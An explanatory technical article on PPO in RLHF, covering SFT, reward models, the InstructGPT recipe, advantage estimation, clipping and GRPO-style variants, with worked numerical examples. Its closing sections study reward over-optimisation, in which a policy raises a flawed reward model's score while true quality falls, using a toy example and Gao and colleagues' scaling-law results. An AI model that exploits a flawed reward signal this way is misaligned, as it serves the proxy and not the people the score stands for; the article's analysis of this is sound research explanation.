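# Why PPO in RLHF trains on the model's own responses instead of fixed human demonstrations

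## Language models, human demonstrations and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of text. People read several answers to the same request and mark the ones they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. The language model then answers many requests, and training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. For this last step, OpenAI's early RLHF systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017.

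PPO trains on text that the language model has just produced. The model answers a batch of requests, a reward model scores the answers, and PPO uses the scores to update the language model's parameters. The answers are then discarded, and the updated model writes new ones. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a simpler method, makes several passes over a fixed collection of good answers. The usual recipe uses SFT first and then PPO. In the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT and describes it as now one part of a larger process called post-training. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with a program that checks a mathematical answer or tests code.

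### A language model as a policy

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), one of the first applications of RLHF to text, trained GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The prompt is the text that the model responds to. From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. It repeats these steps with the longer text until it draws a token that marks the end of the response. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce a different response each time.

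The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position $t$. A three-token response whose tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09. Long products shrink fast: a hundred tokens at 0.9 each come to about 0.00003. A model can therefore give a high probability to every token of some human answer and still almost never produce that exact answer. Programmers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

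The symbol $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where it stands for the policy, the rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each state. In *Lecture 3* of his course on RLHF, Lambert applies these terms to language models. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and an episode runs from the prompt to the end of the response, where the reward arrives. The environment only adds the chosen token to the text, whereas in a video game the screen can also change for reasons outside the player's control. The policy's own choices therefore determine every state after the prompt, and a small change in the probability of an early token can lead to quite different text later, a point that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Large Language Model Post-Training*.

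### Supervised fine-tuning

A demonstration is an answer for the policy to imitate. SFT takes a prompt with its demonstration $y$ and minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

At each position, the policy receives the prompt and the demonstration's preceding tokens, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the demonstration's next token. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so the tokens the policy gave low probabilities have the most influence on training. Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* that this is the same loss used in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, except that for demonstrations developers usually count only the answer's tokens, not the prompt's.

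Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the demonstration is "Air scatters blue light more than red." The policy gives "Air" a 3% probability as the first word and would most often begin with "The". SFT raises the probability of "Air", then the probability of "scatters" following "Air". It doesn't train the policy on what it would have written after "The". In use, though, the policy has to continue from its own opening, good or bad.

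Each epoch (one full pass over the dataset) trains the policy on the same demonstrations. The policy's probabilities for the tokens change between epochs, but the text stays the same. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran SFT for 16 epochs on one set of demonstrations. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first epoch, which is usually a sign of overfitting, but more epochs on the same demonstrations still improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings.

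SFT cannot make use of bad answers. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* that its loss raises the likelihood of every completion in the dataset regardless of reward, so developers tend to filter out incorrect ones beforehand. Contractors wrote most demonstrations in 2022, but according to Lambert, other language models now write most SFT data. He adds that human writers are still needed for novel tasks, and gives healthcare and law as examples. The contrast with PPO remains, because text from another model is also fixed.

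### Preference data and the reward model

Preference data records which of several responses to a prompt people preferred. In Lambert's example, an annotator sees two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue and chooses the one that names the scattering of short wavelengths over the one that ends with "it's basically just physics". One reason to ask for comparisons is that people struggled to give consistent scores on an absolute scale in early experiments by Ziegler and colleagues. Tests on synthetic tasks also suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

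The reward model is usually a language model whose output layer developers have replaced, so that it returns a single number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt and a complete response. Its loss on one comparison, in the form that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used for pairs of summaries, is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\big).$$

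Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability, given the model's scores, that a person prefers the better response. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, turns scores into choice probabilities in this way. If the better response scores 2 and the other 0, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged 0.

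The scores are an imperfect guide to what people like, partly because people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data with 72% accuracy and those of other labellers with 70%. This is close to the rate at which labellers agreed with one another, but the scores still disagreed with the labeller's choice in more than a quarter of comparisons.

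A human label applies only to the responses that the labeller read, but the reward model can score any response, including one that the policy has just produced and nobody will read.

### The InstructGPT recipe

Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, put these parts together to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. They adapted the method from the earlier work on summaries and text continuation, but it is their three-stage version that the RLHF Book calls canonical. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. Each stage had its own set of prompts:

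| Stage | Training prompts | What comes with each prompt | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | A demonstration | Contractors |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses | Mostly SFT models, some from PPO models |
| PPO | 31,144 | Nothing | The policy, during training |

The prompts for the first two stages came from both contractors and OpenAI's customers, while those for PPO came only from customers. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the reward model trained on several times more comparisons than prompts. It made one pass over them. Further passes quickly made it overfit and become clearly less accurate on new comparisons, whereas SFT could run for 16 passes.

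PPO started from a model trained for only two epochs of SFT, with some ordinary pretraining text mixed in. The policy wrote 256,000 responses over the whole run, about eight for each prompt, and the reward model scored them all. The demonstrations shaped the starting model and set the zero of the reward scale, but PPO did not otherwise use them as answers to copy. PPO processes each batch of scored responses in several steps, including a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model.

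### On-policy, off-policy, online and offline

A rollout is a response that the policy generates during training, stored with the probability of each of its tokens. Data is on-policy if it comes from the policy that the next update will change, and off-policy if it comes from anywhere else. Cheng and colleagues express this in terms of training rounds. A rollout from round $k$ is on-policy when training uses it in round $k$ and off-policy in any later round, because the policy has changed since then. Human demonstrations and another model's answers are off-policy from the start.

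Online and offline describe the dataset as a whole. Offline training uses a dataset fixed beforehand, while online training adds new responses as it goes. This distinction overlaps with the one between on-policy and off-policy data, but they are not the same. *BPO* (2024) treats on-policy learning as a special case of online learning. A system that keeps all its old rollouts and adds new ones is online, but much of its data is off-policy. An offline dataset can be on-policy for the first update if developers sample it from the SFT model and start training from that same model. From the second update onwards, the data is out of date.

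SFT on human demonstrations is offline and off-policy, while PPO is online and on-policy, or very nearly so, depending on how many updates it makes before replacing a batch. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) left PPO out of their experiments partly because it uses on-policy samples by design, and it was not clear to them how to run it on a fixed dataset.

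### The sampling loop and the relabelling loop

RLHF can contain two loops, and people have used "online" to describe both. In the sampling loop, which runs without human involvement, the policy generates responses, a fixed reward model scores them, and the policy is updated before generating more. In the relabelling loop, people compare responses from a more recent policy, and developers retrain the reward model with the new comparisons.

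When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise, they updated the policy far more often than the reward model. The policy wrote two million responses in batches of 512, or roughly 3,900 turns of the sampling loop. They trained the reward model 20 times, once before PPO began and 19 times during it, on a total of about 60,000 human labels. They kept collecting labels during PPO because a reward model trained only on the original model's text might judge badly once the policy wrote differently. The new labels turned out to matter for summaries but hardly at all for simpler style tasks. Ouyang and colleagues say that their second and third stages, reward model training and PPO, can also alternate indefinitely, though most of their comparison data came from SFT models.

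Papers on RLHF use "online" and "offline" inconsistently. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) call a run online if new human labels are collected during training, and PPO still generated fresh responses throughout their "offline" runs. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses "online RLHF" only for gathering new human preferences. Stiennon and colleagues retrained the reward model on new labels but called their procedure offline because the labels arrived in large batches. Tang and colleagues (2024) call a method online if it samples responses from the current policy, even when the human preference data is fixed. An experiment with fresh responses and a frozen reward model is therefore offline by Ziegler's definition and online by Tang's. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the field has no agreed definition. The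 argument is easier to follow if "online" and "offline" refer only to where the responses come from and the collection of new labels is named separately, which makes PPO online whether or not new labels are collected.

The sampling loop is puzzling because the model writes its own answers even though people have already written good ones. Unlike a fresh human label, a fresh response from the policy adds no new human judgement, because it is scored by a reward model that is no longer being trained. Before PPO began, OpenAI already had close to 13,000 prompts with answers from contractors it had screened and instructed, and it could have paid for more. Instead, it trained on a quarter of a million answers written by the policy.

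## One PPO cycle step by step

The policy wrote those answers in batches of 512. After each batch, PPO updated the policy on the results, and the updated policy wrote the next batch. InstructGPT's training went through 500 of these cycles. Each cycle has four steps: generate responses, score them, turn the scores into advantages, and update the policy.

PPO uses a reference model and a value model in addition to the policy and the reward model, while SFT needs only the policy. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before PPO, used to measure how far the policy has drifted. The value model predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. Only the policy and the value model change during training. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 4* that four networks of 7 billion parameters each take up about 56 GB of memory, not counting anything else stored during training.

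### Generating the responses

A cycle starts with a batch of prompts that have no answers attached, and the policy answers each one by sampling tokens. A setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten the token probabilities before sampling. Ouyang and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens. At 0.7, for example, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% becomes 88% and 12%. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used 0.7 in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, where they reproduced OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work with open models.

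At temperature 0, the policy always picks the most likely token. Stiennon and colleagues used this setting for their final human evaluations because it gave better summaries than higher temperatures. Temperature 0 would be a poor setting for PPO training, because the policy would give the same answer to a prompt until an update changed it, and PPO would learn nothing about the alternatives.

Along with the text of each rollout, the training program stores the reward model's score. For each token, it also stores the log-probability under the policy that generated it, the log-probability under the reference model, and the value model's prediction. These numbers stay fixed for the rest of the cycle, and each update recomputes only the current policy's log-probabilities and the current value predictions. Unlike a demonstration, which has no such record and is the same training example for any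 model, a rollout is tied to the version of the policy that generated it.

Responses also have to end, so Ouyang and colleagues capped them at about 1,000 tokens. Any cap will cut some responses off mid-sentence, which is a problem for the reward model because it learned from complete answers. Huang and colleagues gave every summary without an end-of-text token a fixed score of −1. Similarly, the PPO pseudocode in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of any response that reaches the maximum length. Both rules also teach the policy to finish within the limit.

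### Scoring the response and penalising drift

The reward model's output is meaningful only at the end of a response. Huang and colleagues printed a reward model's raw output at each token of one summary. Most values were between −2 and −7, but only the last, 0.65 at the end-of-text token, counted as the score.

PPO then subtracts a penalty at every token for drifting away from the reference model. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the reward for token $t$ is

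$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

and the last token also receives the reward model's score.

Suppose a three-token response scores 1.0, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the logarithms of the three probability ratios are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. The policy was then about 1.65 times as likely as the reference model to choose the first token and about 0.82 times as likely to choose the second. The penalties are 0.05, −0.02 and 0.01, so the token rewards are −0.05, 0.02 and 0.99.

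The second token gets a small bonus instead of a penalty because PPO uses the log-ratio of only the token the policy sampled, which can be negative. The KL divergence between the two models at that position is the average log-ratio over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and it is never negative. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) makes the same distinction between the penalty and a true KL divergence. Although some tokens get a bonus, drifting from the reference model lowers the reward on average.

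Ouyang et al. set $\beta$ to 0.02, while Stiennon et al. and Huang et al. used 0.05. These penalties are light, so the policy can move far from the reference model for a modest gain in score. Suppose the log-ratios of a whole response add up to 10, so that the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model to produce it. At a $\beta$ of 0.02, the penalty lowers the response's score by 0.2. On the reward model's scale, a lead of 0.2 corresponds to a 55% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response.

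Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters because of over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses falls.

### From one score to an advantage for each token

Nearly all of the reward in the example arrives at the last token, although the first two may have contributed as much to it. PPO spreads the credit using the value model, which predicts at each position the total reward from there to the end of the response. A token's advantage depends on how the outcome compares with this prediction.

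Ouyang and colleagues started the value model as a copy of the reward model, as Stiennon and colleagues had done, so its first predictions were on roughly the right scale. They used a 6-billion-parameter value model even with the 175-billion-parameter policy. Another design, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as common, uses less compute by attaching a small output layer to the policy itself. Stiennon and colleagues kept the two networks separate because training a shared network to predict rewards could damage the pretrained policy early in training.

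In the example, the value model predicts 0.6 before the first token, 0.7 before the second and 0.5 before the third. After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so the value is 0. For each token, PPO computes a surprise:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the prediction just before token $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. RLHF almost always uses $\gamma = 1$, because the score is for the whole response and there is no reason to give early tokens less credit. The surprise is then the token's own reward plus any change in the prediction. The first token raised the prediction by 0.1 but had a drift penalty of 0.05, so its surprise is 0.05.

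Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) then works backwards from the end of the response. Each token's advantage is its own surprise plus a fraction of the next token's advantage:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}.$$

The third token's advantage is 0.49, since no token follows it. With $\lambda$ at its usual setting of 0.95, the second token's advantage is −0.18 + 0.95 × 0.49, or about 0.29, and the first token's is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2855, or about 0.32.

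| Token | Token reward | Prediction before | Prediction after | Surprise | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.05 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Second | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.18 | 0.29 |
| Third | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The value model's prediction dropped after the second token, which suggests a mistake, but the response still ended better than predicted. Whether PPO makes this token more or less likely depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is just the immediate surprise, −0.18. At $\lambda = 1$, it is 0.31, the total reward from that point on minus the prediction before the token. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the outcome has most of the weight. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the noise that comes from relying on how one random response turned out, but it relies more on the value model, which may be wrong.

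Many implementations, including that of Huang and colleagues, then rescale the advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. If the batch average were 0.35, the first two tokens would have negative advantages, and PPO would make them less likely even though the response did better than the value model predicted. The rest of the example leaves this step out.

### The clipped update

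The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. For each token, PPO computes the importance ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the policy as it now stands and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version that wrote the response. The old policy is easy to confuse with the reference model. The reference model stays the same for the whole run, while the old policy is replaced every cycle. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the objective that PPO maximises, averaged over tokens:

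$$\min\{\rho_t A_t,\ \bar{\rho}_t A_t\}.$$

Here $\bar{\rho}_t$ is the clipped ratio. It equals $\rho_t$ when $\rho_t$ is between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and the nearer limit otherwise. With the common choice $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

At the first update of a cycle, the new and old policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the gradient for a token is its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. SFT uses the same log-probability gradient with a weight of 1 for every token. PPO's first update is therefore SFT on the policy's own text, except that the weights vary by token and can be negative, which lets PPO, unlike SFT, learn from bad answers.

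The clip takes effect once the ratios have moved far enough from 1. Suppose the third token, with its advantage of 0.49, had a probability of 0.20 when the policy drew it and now has one of 0.25, so its ratio is 1.25. The unclipped term is 1.25 × 0.49, or 0.61, and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.49, or 0.59. The objective takes the smaller, 0.59, which no longer depends on the token's probability. The gradient for this token is therefore zero, and PPO stops raising its probability.

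With an advantage of −0.3 and the same ratio, the unclipped term is −0.375 and the clipped term is −0.36. PPO uses the smaller of the two, which is now the unclipped term, so the gradient still lowers the token's probability. This corrects the policy, since the token has become more likely when it should have become less likely. That can happen because all tokens share the same parameters, so an update that favours one token can also raise the probability of another.

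| Advantage | Ratio of 0.75 | Ratio of 1.1 | Ratio of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | Raises the probability | Raises the probability | No gradient |
| −0.3 | No gradient | Lowers the probability | Lowers the probability |

A token's gradient vanishes only when its ratio has already passed the limit in the direction given by its advantage, as *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) also notes. The clip is weaker than a hard limit because it stops only the token's own updates from moving its ratio further, and updates on other tokens can still move that ratio past 1.2. Developers track the share of tokens whose ratios are outside the limits. According to Lambert, the policy is changing too fast if that share exceeds half.

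Clipping also restricts probability increases most for tokens that the policy rarely generates. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability would have to be 1.08. A token with a probability of 0.001 reaches that limit at 0.0012.

The value model learns from the same rollouts. Its target at each token is the old prediction plus the advantage, and its loss is the squared difference between its current prediction and that target. In the example, the targets are 0.92, 0.99 and 0.99. The response turned out better than the old predictions of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, so all three predictions will rise.

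InstructGPT's updates also included the ordinary next-token loss on text from GPT-3's pretraining data, with eight pretraining examples for every rollout. Ouyang and colleagues added this loss because PPO alone made the models worse at some standard tests, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP. The PPO stage therefore trained partly on fixed text that the policy had not written, though none of that text consisted of demonstrations of how to answer the prompts.

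When the updates are finished, the training program discards the rollouts along with their stored probabilities, values and advantages, and the next cycle begins.

### Why reusing a batch needs the ratio and the clip

The simplest policy-gradient methods make one update on each batch and then discard it. Every update therefore requires a full round of generation, which is slow because the model writes its tokens one at a time. PPO makes several updates on each batch. The first update changes the policy, so the later ones use text generated by an earlier version of it.

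The importance ratio corrects for part of this change. Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the new one gives it 0.25. In 1,000 draws from the same position, the old policy would produce the token about 200 times and the new one about 250 times. If each of the 200 counts 1.25 times, the total comes to 250, as if the new policy had done the sampling. The general rule, for any quantity $f$ that depends on a random draw $y$, is

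$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} f(y)\right].$$

The rule is exact, but PPO applies it only in part. Its ratio covers one token and doesn't account for the possibility that the new policy might not have written the text before it. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens so far, but that product can grow quickly. If each of a hundred tokens has a ratio of 1.02, the product is about 7.2, and a few such responses could dominate a batch. The single-token correction is steadier but accurate only while the two policies are close. It also cannot correct for responses the old policy never wrote, since there is nothing to reweight.

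The ratio alone does not keep the policies close. Without a clip, the objective for a token with a positive advantage keeps rising as the token becomes more likely, so repeated updates on the same batch keep raising its probability. Schulman and colleagues report that several updates on one batch with the plain policy-gradient loss often changed the policy enough to ruin it.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared ways of limiting policy updates on seven simulated robot tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. The policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. Scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Using the ratio without a clip or penalty gave an average score of −0.39, worse than acting at random, largely because of a very low score on one task. Clipping at 0.2 gave 0.82, while clipping at 0.1 and 0.3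 gave 0.76 and 0.70. Versions that replaced the clip with a KL penalty for moving away from the old policy scored between 0.62 and 0.74.

These results explain why PPO has a clip, but they come from 2017 experiments on robots that learned to move from scratch. A language model can already write when PPO starts, and developers train it with very small steps. Lambert argues in *Reinforcement Learning* that limits on update size matter much less in this setting, partly because the penalty for drifting from the reference model already restrains the policy.

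Huang and colleagues turned off dropout, a common training technique that switches off random parts of a network, because PPO depends on exact probabilities. With dropout on, the same policy gives slightly different probabilities each time it processes the same text, so the ratios are not 1 even before the first update.

### How many times PPO uses each response

InstructGPT's training made only one pass over each batch of responses. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 at random into eight minibatches of 64 and made one update on each, so every response was used in exactly one update. Over 500 cycles this comes to 4,000 updates. Descriptions of PPO often say that it makes several passes over each batch, which the algorithm allows and which Schulman and colleagues presented as a main advantage over earlier methods.

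The clip still matters when PPO makes only one pass over the batch. All the ratios are 1 for the first minibatch, but by the eighth the policy has been updated seven times since it generated the responses, so the ratios can differ from 1. The clip would have no effect only if the whole batch were used in a single update.

The earlier summarisation work did make several passes. Stiennon and colleagues ran four inner epochs on each batch, and Huang and colleagues followed them.

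| | InstructGPT (2022) | OpenAI's summarisation models (2020) | Hugging Face reproduction (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses in the whole run | 256,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Responses per cycle | 512 | 512 or 256, depending on model size | 512 |
| Cycles | 500 | About 1,950 or 3,900 | About 1,950 |
| Inner epochs | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Penalty strength $\beta$ | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The number of inner epochs doesn't reliably indicate how old the data gets. Huang and colleagues did not split their batches, so each inner epoch was a single update on all 512 responses. Their policy lag, the number of updates since the policy generated the responses, never exceeded three. InstructGPT's reached seven, although it used each response only once. The two figures are not directly comparable because the updates differed in size. Lambert gives two to six inner epochs as the typical range for PPO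 on language models and warns that beyond about six, the policy has moved too far from the one that generated the data. Some systems now train on rollouts that are many more updates old than those of Huang and colleagues or InstructGPT.

PPO reuses prompts but not responses. InstructGPT's PPO run used each prompt about eight times, with a newly sampled answer each time. Huang and colleagues went through their 116,722 prompts about eight and a half times, shuffling them before each pass. This is the clearest practical difference from SFT. Sixteen epochs of SFT train the policy on the same answer to a prompt sixteen times, while eight passes of PPO train it on eight answers, each written by a later version of the policy and scored separately. If an early answer scored badly, training has already made it less likely by the time the prompt returns.

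### What GRPO and the REINFORCE variants change

PPO's value model takes up as much memory as another language model, needs its own training, and produces misleading advantages when its predictions are poor. Several newer methods drop it and compare responses with one another instead.

REINFORCE, from 1992, is the oldest of these policy-gradient methods. It multiplies the log-probability of a response by the response's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward in the batch. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, also samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's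 rewards.

Suppose four answers to one prompt score 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Their average is 0.4 and their standard deviation is about 0.37. GRPO gives them advantages of 1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07, while RLOO gives them 0.80, 0, −0.27 and −0.53. The two sets differ only in scale. Both methods give every token in an answer the same advantage, so a good sentence in a bad answer becomes less likely along with the rest of the answer. PPO uses a value model to estimate a separate advantage for each token, so in principle it can give the good sentence a higher advantage than the rest.

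Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it gives more weight to an unusual answer when the policy nearly always or nearly never solves the problem. A correct answer gets an advantage of about 2.6 if it is the only correct one of eight, but only 1 if four of the eight are correct. Dr. GRPO, a variant, omits the division to remove this bias, though Lambert points out that a rare success on a hard problem may be what the policy should learn from. With either method, a group provides no signal if all its answers score the same.

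GRPO also applies the penalty for drift at a different point. PPO subtracts it from the token rewards before computing advantages, so in the earlier example, the third token's drift also lowers the first token's advantage a little. The standard form of GRPO adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term, so each token is penalized only for its own drift. Many developers who train models on reasoning problems have dropped the penalty.

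GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO still train on fresh text from the policy. GRPO relies on sampling more than PPO does, because it needs a group of answers to each prompt to compute an advantage. It also keeps PPO's ratio and clip, so it can make several updates on a batch. REINFORCE and RLOO in their basic forms have neither, and make one update per batch.

Later variants mostly change the clipping. DAPO raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets the probability of unlikely tokens increase more. CISPO limits each token's weight but never sets its gradient to zero, so a rare but important reasoning step can keep becoming more likely. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. Averaging over many tokens reduces variation so much that its usual limits are 0.9997 and 1.0004.

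By 2026, PPO was no longer the default. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the change through published recipes. InstructGPT's three stages were the standard in 2022 and 2023. In 2024, open recipes such as Llama 3 and Tülu 3 added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without generating new responses, between SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In 2025, DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems the main part of the recipe, using GRPO. GRPO and its variants have been the most popular algorithms for such training since then, and much of the recent algorithm research has tried to keep them stable on very large models.

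*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (August 2026) still develops PPO with a value model for language models. The newest technique in the survey by Lambert and Timbers is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which developers use to combine several specialist models into one. As in PPO, the model trains on its own responses, but the specialists' probabilities for each token replace the reward model's score.

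## How the model's own samples change the training data over time

When PPO raises the probability of an answer that scored well, that answer turns up more often in the next batch, where training can raise its probability again. An answer that scores badly turns up less often and has less and less effect on later updates. As long as the prompts and the reward model stay the same, any change in the training data comes from the policy.

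### A policy with three possible answers

Suppose a policy has only three possible answers to some prompt. It gives A with probability 0.70, B with 0.25 and C with 0.05, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, replace PPO's gradient steps with an idealised update that multiplies each probability by $e^{0.5 \times \text{score}}$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

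$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{0.5\, r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p_{\text{old}}(y')\, e^{0.5\, r(y')}}.$$

The multipliers are 1 for A, 1.65 for B and 4.48 for C. In the first round, multiplying these by the current probabilities gives 0.70, 0.41 and 0.22, which add up to about 1.34. C's new probability is therefore 0.22/1.34, or roughly 17%.

| | A | B | C | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
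| Start | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.40 |
| After round 1 | 52% | 31% | 17% | 0.81 |
| After round 2 | 29% | 29% | 42% | 1.55 |
| After round 3 | 11% | 18% | 71% | 2.31 |

In a batch of 512 answers to this prompt, C would appear about 26 times at the start and 365 times after three rounds. Its multiplier is the same in every round, but its share rises by 12 percentage points in the first round and 25 in the second because the second round starts with a larger share.

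B always scores 1, but its share rises in the first round and falls in the next two because it competes mainly with A, which scores 0, at first and with C later. PPO produces a similar reversal through the value model, whose predictions rise with the policy's average score. B's advantage is 0.60 when the prediction is 0.40, but it falls to −0.55 when the prediction reaches 1.55, and PPO then makes B less likely.

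SFT on demonstrations of B would never raise the probability of C, because any probability that B gains has to come from the other two answers. A contractor who had thought of C could have written it as a demonstration.

The idealised update raises C's probability more reliably than PPO would, because PPO has to sample an answer before it can reinforce it. If C's probability stayed at 5%, there would be a 66% chance that none of the eight or so answers InstructGPT's policy gave to each prompt was C. Training on other prompts can help, since the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt and a habit that scores well on one may carry over to others. But multiplying a probability of zero cannot raise it, and an answer that the policy gives once in a billion draws has little more chance of being reinforced.

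### The same loop with a wrong score

Now suppose C's true value is −1, but the reward model still gives it a 3. The scores for A and B match their true values of 0 and 1. Training depends only on the scores, so the probabilities change exactly as before.

| | C's share | Mean score | Mean true value | Pairs the reward model ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 79% |
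| After round 1 | 17% | 0.81 | 0.14 | 54% |
| After round 2 | 42% | 1.55 | −0.14 | 26% |
| After round 3 | 71% | 2.31 | −0.53 | 9% |

The last column shows why developers could miss the fault. It covers pairs of different answers sampled from the policy at each stage. At the start, 79% of those pairs are A against B, which the reward model ranks correctly. A developer who tested it on these pairs would find it slightly more accurate than InstructGPT's reward models, which scored 72%. After three rounds, the reward model is unchanged, but 91% of the pairs include C, and it ranks all of those incorrectly.

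*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a similar example, in which the starting policy produces the overrated answer only 2% of the time. The reward again rises with true quality across the answers that the policy usually gives, but optimisation still moves probability onto the rare bad one.

SFT on demonstrations of B cannot lead the policy to C, so it would have protected the policy here, where C is a mistake, just as it held the policy back earlier, when C was a discovery.

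### Over-optimisation

In the example with the wrong score, the mean score rises while the true value falls, which is over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how over-optimisation develops over a PPO run. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then used PPO to train policies on a small model's scores, and treated the large model's scores as the true quality.

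They measured the policy's drift as $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. True quality, relative to the start, followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that they fitted to the results. Quality rises while $d$ is small, but the logarithm keeps growing and eventually cancels the gain. The peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. If $a$ were three times $b$, the peak would come at a $d$ of 7.4, which is a KL divergence of about 55, and quality would be back at its starting level at a KL divergence of about 400. Gao and colleagues doubt that the formula holds very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

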